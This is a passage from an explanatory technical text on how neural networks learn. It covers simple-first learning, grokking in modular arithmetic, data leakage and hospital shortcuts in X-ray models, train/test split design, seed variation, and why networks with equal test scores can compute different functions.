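Suppose r = 0.01, u starts at 0.0001, and two patterns have strengths 1 and 0.1. After about 460 steps, the network has learned half of the stronger pattern but only 0.25% of the weaker one. A one-layer model with strengths in the same ratio would have learned 6.7% of the weaker pattern by the time it had learned half of the stronger one. The two-layer network's loss hardly changes between steps 900 and 2,000, so training may look finished, but at step 2,000 the network still has about 95% of the weaker pattern to learn.

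Saxe and colleagues note that a linear network with N hidden units learns only the N strongest patterns, however long it trains. They also found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network, but warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks reproduce several features of how children learn concepts, including a gradual separation of categories.

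### Simple patterns first

Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Theodosis describes an experiment that measured how much of a network's performance a linear classifier could account for during training. At first, the classifier accounted for all of the network's performance. The two diverged only when the classifier was close to the best accuracy it could reach.

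This order becomes a problem when a complex pattern has no simple part to learn first. The standard example is parity, the task of saying whether a chosen set of inputs contains an odd number of 1s. If the set has more than one member, no single input correlates with the answer, so the gradient carries almost no information about which inputs belong to the set. For a random set chosen from d inputs, the number of gradient steps needed grows exponentially with d. In practice, gradient descent would not find the answer, even though a small network could represent it and ordinary algebra can find it from noise-free examples.

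Networks can learn parity when only a few inputs are relevant, so it is useful for studying how learning order affects the finished network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks with 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but eventually got both right on new data.

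The follow-up *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations, and the hard one only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it. Yet the hard feature was at least as important for the output. The researchers could reverse the network's answer about either feature by moving the activations along that feature's direction, and the hard feature needed a smaller move.

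To test whether learning order caused the gap, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also arises partly because a network can compute parity through different intermediate steps, which spread the relevant information over several activation patterns. Counting all activity related to the four inputs was not enough to eliminate the gap, but the gap disappeared when the researchers also trained the hard feature first.

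The bias has exceptions. In one experiment, a ResNet (a type of image network) devoted more of its activations to shape than to colour, although it learned colour faster. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, the simple networks ended up slightly favouring the hard feature, even though the easy one had dominated earlier. The space a feature takes up therefore doesn't reliably show when the network learned it.

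By a common similarity measure, a network trained on both features in the 2025 paper closely resembled one trained only on the easy feature and differed greatly from one trained only on the hard feature. Comparing networks this way can therefore miss half of what a network does.

### Grokking replaces memorised answers with a method

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Grokking* for modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 7 = 3. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed little improvement on new equations until step 100,000 and approached full accuracy on them only near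 step 1,000,000.

The held-out loss in this run rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then fell again, so ordinary early stopping would have ended training before the network learned the rule.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule for addition modulo 113. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network turns each number a into a position on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is a frequency. It then combines the positions of a and b:

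cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

From these, the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On the 12-hour dial, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Their sum, 450 degrees, is the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer would get 0.998 and the correct one 1, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies, which all peak together only at the correct answer.

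Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. For 433 of the 512 hidden units in one layer, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. Most of these units therefore have a definite property, a wave over pairs of numbers.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could track it during training. They removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training data. They also measured the loss with only those frequencies kept.

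| Phase | Epochs | Loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network gradually builds the general method while its test loss barely changes. Its performance then improves suddenly when it loses the memorised answers that were interfering with that method.

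### What weight decay does

The memorising and general solutions both fit the training data, but the general one needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it even when the training error is almost zero. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and weaker weight decay delayed grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes learning modular addition as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit.

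*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) supports this account by varying the learning rule. Standard gradient training led to grokking. Several rules whose updates are not gradients of the loss also fitted the training data, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. The paper proposes that weight decay normally removes weight that does not affect the training outputs, whereas these rules can preserve it. In nine configurations, each run with three seeds, the amount of such weight at the end of training did not overlap between the runs that grokked and those that did not.

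Weight decay cannot fully explain the delay, though, because the best-known run by Power and colleagues did not use it. In other experiments, they found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including the size of the initial weights and instabilities in optimisers such as Adam, but also finds that weight decay acts as a threshold for the wave patterns to form.

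He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain where each unit's frequency comes from. A unit's random starting weights contain a mixture of frequencies. Frequencies that start larger and better aligned between the two layers grow faster, until one dominates the unit. Weight decay then removes the rest. When memorising the training data, their network first learned pairs that appeared there in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero before it memorised those as well.

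The two accounts differ on the total size of the weights, which fell during circuit formation in the transformer but kept growing during the first stage of generalisation in He and colleagues' two-layer network. The exact phases may therefore depend on the network and training settings.

Grokking is strongest in small artificial tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) found it in image, text and molecule data, but in a weaker form and with a slightly unusual setup. Even in arithmetic, the delay before the network generalizes shrinks when the training set is larger.

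### When longer training removes something

Too much weight decay can erase what a network has already learned. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decays. Some networks memorised the training data, some grokked, some never fitted the data, and some forgot what they had learned. One network that forgot reached 94.8% accuracy on its training data but ended at 20.4%. Its weight decay was about ten times as strong as in the paper's example of grokking.

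Long training without weight decay can make a network generalize worse. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on a subset of handwritten digits for about ten million steps. Test accuracy peaked around step 1,000,000 and then fell to about 50%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing, while training accuracy remained perfect. They report a similar collapse for modular addition.

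Researchers link the collapse to abnormal structure in the weights. After they randomly shuffled the entries of a weight matrix, which should destroy any learned pattern, some directions were still far stronger than chance would produce. In the digit network, they traced specific cases to the memorisation of a single training example. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), an earlier workshop paper, reports that with weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly and then levelled off. It is unclear how common such collapses are in larger networks with ordinary training, since few people train even a small network for ten million steps.

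### Following features through training

Accuracy shows when a network's behaviour changes, but not what happens to its features. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed the features themselves. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them through a series of layers. They trained a 12-layer one on ImageNet for 300 epochs and fitted sparse autoencoders to its activations at different layers and checkpoints (saved copies of the network). They matched features by comparing how strongly each responded to the same images.

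Features often moved between layers, mostly early in training and mostly towards the input. Where movement was greatest, features shifted by about 2.5 layers on average. The share of features that moved more than one layer towards the output never exceeded about 4%. At epoch 1, images of a single class were the main activators of 70 of the 825 tracked features, compared with 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300.

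Järve and colleagues found that features in deeper layers settled first, while in an earlier result described by Theodosis, layers near the input generally reached their final state first. Both could be true, because the earlier result compared whole layers and Järve and colleagues tracked where individual features were easiest to detect. The migration results also depend on the autoencoders, since a feature may seem to disappear because an autoencoder failed to recover it. The researchers leave repeated runs with other seeds to future work.

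Other studies track how many directions a network's activations or weights use, without identifying the features. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) examined 4,084 small networks trained on artificial data. In 187 of them, the activations in some layer collapsed to little more than one direction and later spread out again. About 83% of these 187 networks reached a very low training loss, compared with 27% of the others. Measuring the number of directions only at the end of training would have grouped the 187 with networks that never collapsed.

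*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) shows that even when test accuracy rises, it can be too early to measure a network's structure. In two runs on modular arithmetic with different limits on weight size, the representations of numbers used about 46 and 48 directions at that point. After much longer training, the first run still used about 42, but the second used only about 12. The first had generalised only partially, and the early measurement did not reveal this difference. In the simpler networks that did generalise, the early measurement was three to five times the final value, and in transformers it was 1.3 to 1.5 times.

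The reduction came at least 10,000 steps after the rise in accuracy. In a study that Truong cites, however, a different measure, based on wave patterns, reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before the rise. There is no single moment when a network's internal structure is complete.

### What a single checkpoint can show

One checkpoint is enough to test what a network computes at that step, but not to tell why a feature is weak or missing.

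Suppose a linear model has a weight of 0.049 after 50 steps. With the settings from the first example, this weight could belong to a strong input variable that has little effect on the target, and already be close to its final value. It could also belong to a weak input variable whose best weight is 1 and which the model has barely begun to learn. A second checkpoint at step 100 would distinguish the two cases, because the weight would still be 0.049 in the first but 0.095 in the second.

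Comparing two checkpoints can still mislead if both fall on a plateau. In the deep linear example, the loss is nearly the same at steps 900 and 2,000, although the network has yet to learn most of the weaker pattern. A better check is to train well past the point where accuracy levels off and see whether the feature has stopped changing.

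## How does the split into training and test data shape the result?

Test examples have no direct effect on the weights. Gradient descent uses only the loss on the training examples, so changing or deleting a test example leaves every update the same. But how researchers split the data still affects which network they end up with and what they believe it has learned.

Besides training and test data, a common split includes validation data, which help researchers choose between checkpoints and settings such as the strength of weight decay. The split determines which examples the weights have to fit and, through the validation score, which checkpoint and settings the researchers keep. It also defines what counts as generalising, because a pattern is considered general if it still works on the held-out data.

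### A mark on every scan

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, each provide half of a collection of chest scans. At A, 80% of the patients are sick, compared with 20% at B, and every scan carries a mark that identifies the hospital. A network that uses only the mark, and labels A's patients sick and B's healthy, is right 80% of the time. A random split puts both hospitals in the test data in the same proportions, so the network's test accuracy is also 80%. At a new hospital, half of the patients are sick and all scans carry the same unfamiliar mark. The network gives every patient there the same label, so it is right half of the time, which is no better than chance.

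Suppose a second network uses a sign in the lungs that gives the right answer for 75% of patients, sick or healthy, at every hospital. On validation data from A and B, the network that uses the mark is more accurate, with 80% correct against 75%. On scans from C, its accuracy is only 50%, while the second network still gets 75% right. Researchers who choose by accuracy on the random split will keep the network that is useless at other hospitals.

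Adding the lung sign to the other clue lowers the cross-entropy at A and B but not the number of errors, as with the leopard photographs. The odds that a patient at A is sick are 4 to 1 before anyone looks at the lungs. Healthy-looking lungs divide these odds by 3, which leaves 4 to 3, so "sick" is still the best answer for every patient at A.

Testing at C exposes the shortcut, which is the researchers' term for a pattern that predicts the answer in the available data but not where people want to use the network. The test does not prevent the network from learning the shortcut, because the network still trains on A and B, where using the mark lowers the loss as much as before. The poor score at C makes a difference only if the researchers respond to it. They could train on A alone, where the mark is the same on every scan and so cannot help, but this would halve the data and teach the network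 an illness rate of 80%. The mark does predict illness at A and B, so it is debatable whether a network that uses it has learned an artefact.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar problem in real X-rays. They used 158,323 images from three American sources. The share of images labeled with pneumonia was 34.2% for Mount Sinai, 1.2% for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% for Indiana. The researchers attribute Mount Sinai's high rate to sicker patients and to labels that also counted possible cases.

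They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two places, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Within Mount Sinai alone it scored 0.805, and within the NIH 0.733. The combined score of 0.931 was higher than both because it also includes pairs of images from different hospitals, and telling the hospitals apart is enough to rank most of those pairs correctly.

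Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. The AUC of a ranking with only two levels is the average of these two shares.

Networks trained on data from only one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so the drop there does not mean that combining the hospitals made the network worse. The combined network may even have been better. All of these scores are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia.

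To isolate the effect of the hospitals' different pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
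| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the training hospitals and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. When the diagnosis was equally common at the training hospitals, the two scores were almost the same. Choosing training examples so that the mark doesn't predict the diagnosis therefore removes the reward for using it during training. Testing the network at another hospital can't remove that reward.

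Removing the visible marks would probably not have hidden which hospital an image came from. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but in a sample of NIH images, almost three quarters of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital.

The researchers used early stopping, but their validation images came from the same hospitals as the training images, so a network could raise its validation score by recognising the hospital.

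### COVID-19 and the limits of a new hospital

Early data sets for detecting COVID-19 had an even worse problem, because their positive and negative images came from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one, with all 112,120 negative images from the NIH and all 408 positive ones from a collection of figures from publications and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. Nobody could test for this by holding out one source, because the training data would then contain only positive or only negative images.

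DeGrave and colleagues instead tested the network on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. When they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first data set, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The Spanish images came from a single region, but the positive and negative ones still came from different collections and periods. Simpler models also did worse when tested on the other data set.

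To find out what the network was using, they swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image. With the new marker, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. This is direct evidence that the marker affected the output, though it comes from a single pair of images.

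A good score at a new hospital can also be misleading. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women have the disease at both the training hospitals and the new one, a network can score well by using sex as a shortcut. Some of the remaining 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts too.

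Researchers can also check the data for specific shortcuts before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect only one kind of difference, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the data contain that shortcut. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 data set, but not in three data sets assembled by medical professionals. The method can only find shortcuts for which someone has built a detector.

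### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when collecting, sampling or processing data creates a relationship that helps a model on the test data but would not hold for the cases people care about. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only papers that someone had checked and criticised, so they are a lower bound and do not show how common leakage is.

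Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of data leakage. Four come from failing to separate training and test data properly: having no test set, processing all the data together before splitting them, using the test data to select input variables, and leaving duplicates in both parts. The fifth is giving the model an input variable it should not have. The other three are using test data from before the training period, test cases related to training cases, and test cases that do not represent the population of interest.

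Leakage can affect what a network learns or only how well it appears to perform. In one study, the input variables for predicting high blood pressure included drugs for high blood pressure. Training on such data strongly favors relying on the drugs. By contrast, deleting test cases that also occur in the training data changes the score but not the weights.

Leakage between training and test data can greatly affect scientific conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan checked studies that predict civil wars and found leakage in every one that claimed a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much simpler method. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

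### Near-duplicates among proteins

Drug researchers train networks to predict how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein. They usually train on data from a database called PDBbind and test on a benchmark called CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025), Graber, Stockinger and colleagues found that 49% of the test complexes (each a protein with a molecule bound to it) closely resembled a training complex, usually with a similar binding strength.

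Graber and colleagues first tried a simple lookup method, which predicts a complex's binding strength by averaging those of the five most similar training complexes. It did about as well as some published networks. They then removed training complexes that resembled test complexes, along with many that resembled each other, and retrained several networks. The table shows the typical error, where one unit is a tenfold difference in binding strength.

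| Method | Original training data | Cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the researchers' network | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without any protein data | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of 11 to a factor of 30. With the original data, GEMS did better than the lookup method even when it received no information about the protein, so its predictions could not have been based on how the protein and ligand fit together.

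The duplicates also seem to have changed what the networks learned. Of the 285 test complexes, 144 had no close match even in the original training data. On these, GEMS had a typical error of 1.483 after training on the original data and 1.367 after training on the smaller, cleaned data. The test complexes were the same both times, so easier test cases cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that near-duplicates encourage networks to memorise groups of similar complexes.

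Duplicates can also mislead researchers when they choose a model's settings. When Graber and colleagues gave GEMS extra inputs from protein and chemistry language models, its validation score on the original data kept improving, but its test score did not. On the cleaned data, both improved. But they also revised the design of GEMS after poor first results on the cleaned data, so the benchmark may have influenced their choices.

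Other recent work shows the same pattern. *Refnd* (2026) tested a small network that predicts a property of peptides, short chains of amino acids. After a random split, its predictions had a correlation of 0.729 with the true values for peptides with a very similar neighbour in the training data and 0.498 for those without one, though unusual peptides may also be harder to predict for other reasons. According to *HonestAffinity* (2026), the correlations of several published models fell by 0.10 to 0.20 on a stricter split of PDBbind. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and validation data of another drug discovery benchmark.

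### Splits by group, source and time

Researchers usually keep related examples on the same side of the split, but which relations matter depends on the intended use. In *When Labels Are Scarce*, Mallick and Choi (2026) train networks to recognise machine faults from half-second pieces of vibration recordings. A random split can put nearly identical pieces of one recording in both the training and test data. Keeping each recording on one side prevents this, but two recordings may still come from the same bearing, so a network could recognise the bearing instead of the fault. Testing on bearings that are absent from the training data checks for this.

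When each example is a pair, whether the test data are new to a network can depend on whether one counts the pairs or their parts. *Towards Precision Protein-Ligand Affinity Prediction Benchmark* (2025) compared a benchmark of protein-molecule pairs with the structures used to train Boltz-2, a network that predicts how molecules fit together. Only 119 of the benchmark's 31,824 pairs overlapped with the main source of those structures, but 246 of its 444 proteins and 47 of its 72 small molecules did.

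DataSAIL, a program for splitting data, can separate groups of similar small molecules, groups of similar proteins, or both. The *Addendum* to the DataSAIL paper reports a leakage score of 0.633 when the program separates only the small-molecule groups, 0.545 when it separates only the protein groups, and 0.428 when it separates both. DataSAIL is designed to minimise this score, so the drop is expected, but the comparison shows that separating only one kind of group leaves much of the similarity in place.

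A split by source holds out an entire hospital, laboratory or region, as in the example with hospital C. It can reveal that a network relies on local equipment and habits, but it misses shortcuts that are present at every source. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

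A split by time puts earlier cases in the training set and later ones in the test set. Suppose a quantity changes slowly from day to day. If the test days are chosen at random, a network can estimate Tuesday's value from Monday's and Wednesday's, but a forecaster on Monday does not have Wednesday's value. Testing on later data removes this advantage and also shows whether a pattern lasts.

The split into training and test data can show that a pattern fails on new data, but not why. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 network with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays reached only 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year later, so the patients, the virus or the equipment may have changed. But the two periods also overlapped, so time may not be the reason.

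### How much data to train on

The share of examples used for training can determine whether a network learns a rule, even when all the examples come from the same source. The effect is clear in modular arithmetic because researchers can list every possible equation and choose how many to train on.

Nanda and colleagues trained networks to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. They found that networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately. Those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, meaning that they generalised long after fitting the training data, and those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. All of the networks fitted their training data quickly, so the difference did not show in training accuracy.

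Power and colleagues measured the delay for a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects. When they trained on about 25% to 30% of the equations, each percentage point less data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, networks trained on 25% of the equations take five to eight times as long to generalise as those trained on 30%. But for the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training equations without generalising, even when trained on 95% of all the equations.

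*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) describes a threshold in the amount of training data for modular addition. The network only memorised when it had less data than this, but with more, the time to generalise fell from 3,500 steps to 500, about as long as memorising took. The threshold depends on the task and even on how the numbers are written. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), networks needed between 4,000 and 8,000 different integers in base 8 to generalise without a long delay, but only about 500 in base 6.

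The split therefore affects the weights themselves. Early in training, a network trained on 30% of the pairs will mostly contain memorised answers, while one trained on 60% may already use the general method. Someone who examined only the first network might conclude that this kind of network cannot learn the rule. However, the thresholds come from small artificial tasks with exact rules, and most real data have no comparable point at which accuracy jumps to 100%.

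### Luck in the split and luck in the seed

Using more data for training leaves less for testing, which makes the test score less reliable. If a network's true accuracy is 80% and the test set has n random cases, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With 200 cases, this is 2.8 percentage points, so a different random split could easily change the score by three points even if the network were equally good.

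The seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, also adds variation. Suppose it changes accuracy by a standard deviation of one point, independently of the split. Combined with the 2.8 points from the split, this gives the accuracy of a single run a standard deviation of √(2.8² + 1²), or about 3.0 points. Averaging ten seeds on one split reduces this only to 2.8, because all ten networks are tested on the same cases. Averaging ten different splits with one seed each would reduce it to about 0.9 if the splits were independent. In practice the splits share many examples, so the improvement is smaller.

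The seed can affect the score as much as the split does. On one of Mallick and Choi's bearing data sets, their network scored an average of 64.5 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across three seeds with the same splits. On a gearbox data set, it scored 69.3 and 52.9 on two different splits with the same seed. These are different data sets with few runs, so they cannot show which effect is larger in general, but either can be larger than the differences between methods that papers often report.

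Researchers can separate the effect of the split from that of the random seed by training networks with several seeds on each of several splits. If scores vary more between splits than between seeds on the same split, the choice of examples matters more than the seed. In the same experiment, a feature that appears with every seed on one split but is missing on the others probably depends on particular training examples.

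## Do two networks trained on the same data learn the same features?

Two networks trained on the same data usually share some features but not all, even if they have the same design and the same test score. Their weights nearly always differ because training starts from random values, but some of these differences don't change what the networks compute.

### Different weights, same function

The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. If two units swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer still adds up the same terms. A layer of n units has n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 possible orders. The network that predicted students' grades has 31 units in each hidden layer, so each layer has about 8 × 10³³ possible orders, all of which give the same predictions.

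ReLU units also allow scaling. For any positive number c,

a · max(0, w·x + b) = (a/c) · max(0, cw·x + cb)

where w stands for the unit's incoming weights, b for its bias and a for its outgoing weight. The tenfold rescaling of h₂ in the small network from the beginning is an example. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering works with any activation function, whereas free scaling fails for functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. A tanh unit allows only a change of sign. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of its bias and all its weights changes nothing.

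A transformer's weights can vary even more without changing its behavior, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In a transformer's attention layers, a score determines how much information passes from one token to another. To compute it, the network multiplies one token's activations by a grid of weights Q and the other's by a grid K. It then multiplies the two results entry by entry and adds up the products. The score depends on Q and K only through the product QKᵀ, so for any invertible matrix G, replacing Q with QG⁻¹ and K with KGᵀ leaves every score the same. A single weight in Q can therefore take almost any value without changing the network's behavior, as long as other weights change to compensate.

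Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights apart from order and sign, according to the survey by Zhao and colleagues. ReLU networks that compute the same function can differ in more than the order and scale of their weights. For example, the unit max(0, ax + b) with a = 0 always outputs 0, whether b is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns 0 into −1. Experiments cited in the survey suggest that such differences are rarer in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

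### Same answers on the data, different functions

These theorems apply to networks that agree on every possible input, but training only rewards agreement with the examples. The two small networks from the beginning both report whether exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | max(0, x₁ + x₂) | max(0, x₁ − x₂) |
| h₂ | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | max(0, x₂ − x₁) |
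| Output | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |

Networks A and B give the same answers for all four combinations of 0 and 1, but their units represent different things. In network A, h₁ equals the number of inputs that are 1, and h₂ is active only when both are. In network B, h₁ is active only when the first input alone is 1, and h₂ only when the second alone is. At (0.5, 0.5), network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0. Reordering or rescaling a network's units leaves its output unchanged for every input, so neither could turn network A into network B.

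If the inputs are probabilities, both answers make sense. Suppose two coins each have a 0.5 chance of landing heads. The chance of exactly one head is 1 if they always land on opposite sides, which matches network A's answer, and 0 if they always land on the same side, which matches network B's. Every input in the four training examples is 0 or 1, meaning certain, so the examples don't determine how the two events are connected.

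Gradient descent finds both solutions. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 two-unit ReLU networks on this task from different random starting weights, with inputs coded as −1 and 1. The 296 that reached a loss close to zero fell into six types. After translation back to 0 and 1, network A corresponds to a type with 34 runs and network B to one with 83. The weights listed for the six types show that they compute only two different functions inside the square between the training points, ignoring a constant shift and scale. Network A's function appeared in 156 runs and network B's in 140. The data, design and optimiser were the same each time, so only the seed determined which function a network learned. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive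 Or Problem* (2019) also found that ReLU networks trained on this task settled on two solutions, both consistent with the rules of probability.

Larger networks may differ less than they seem to. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes the hypothesis that, after a suitable reordering of units, networks with low loss are linearly connected, meaning that averaging their weights would give another network with low loss. This fails for networks A and B. Averaging their weights in the order shown gives an output of −0.25 for (0, 1), where the correct answer is 1, and 0.75 for (1, 1), where it is 0. The other order does no better. But A and B have only two units each to match up, so we can infer little about wide networks from them. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which removing the effects of order and scale made trained networks more linearly connected.

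### Where the data are silent

The design of a network also affects how it handles inputs unlike its training data. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained three designs on 60,000 handwritten digits to reproduce the input image. All three did well on new digits and even on blends of two digits. On other kinds of images, only the convolutional network came reasonably close to reproducing the input, although the other two had also learned solutions consistent with the training data.

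Zhang and colleagues also worked out exactly how the seed matters in the simplest case, a one-layer linear network trained on a single image. Each gradient step changes the weights only in the direction of that image. Any new image x is the sum of a part x₁ that is proportional to the training image and a part x₂ at right angles to it, and the trained network outputs

f(x) = x₁ + Rx₂

where R is a random matrix that depends only on the starting weights. Suppose images have just two pixels and the training image is (1, 0). Training makes the network reproduce (1, 0), but it never changes the weights that multiply the second pixel. If these started at 0.3 and −0.2, the network turns the image (0, 1) into (0.3, −0.2), and a different seed gives a different answer. Weight decay would gradually shrink these leftover weights to zero, so networks with different seeds would come to agree, though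 they still wouldn't reproduce the second pixel.

### What equal test scores can hide

A test set normally resembles the training set, so it may not reveal such differences. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification, meaning that many different predictors do about equally well on held-out data. Two predictors can have the same error and still disagree. If the true value is 10, predictions of 9 and 11 are both off by 1 but differ from each other by 2.

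In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in forecasts of how much large American companies' share prices would fluctuate the next day. They combined four network designs with three optimisers: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and the newer Muon. They trained each combination 13 times with different seeds, and the test set had 564,795 observations. In 59 of the 66 comparisons between combinations, the average test errors were statistically indistinguishable.

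To separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the seed, the researchers trained networks from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, changing only the optimiser. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the networks' predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs with either optimiser. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the networks' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

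The networks also relied on different parts of the past. In one design that processes a series step by step, the network trained with Adam relied mostly on recent days, while the one trained with Muon gave more weight to a band of days further back. Among share portfolios built from the forecasts, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between those with similar returns for their risk.

Share prices are a good place to look for underspecification because most of their variation is hard to predict, so several patterns can fit about equally well. A simple linear model with hand-chosen averages had a lower error than any of the networks. A task with clearer answers may leave less room for networks to disagree. The differences between the networks' predictions were also modest compared with their forecast errors. Still, a single network's test score would not show whether its emphasis on recent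 days came from the market or from Adam.

Some researchers want to put this influence to use. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that people should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for their speed. Their main example compares SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam, with Shampoo. All three follow the rule

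w ← w − ηP · (gradient)

with different matrices P. For SGD, P has no effect, and for AdamW it rescales each weight's step separately. Shampoo's P also has entries that link different weights, so a step in one weight can take account of a simultaneous change in another. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that this avoids wasteful movements that spread information over more directions than necessary.

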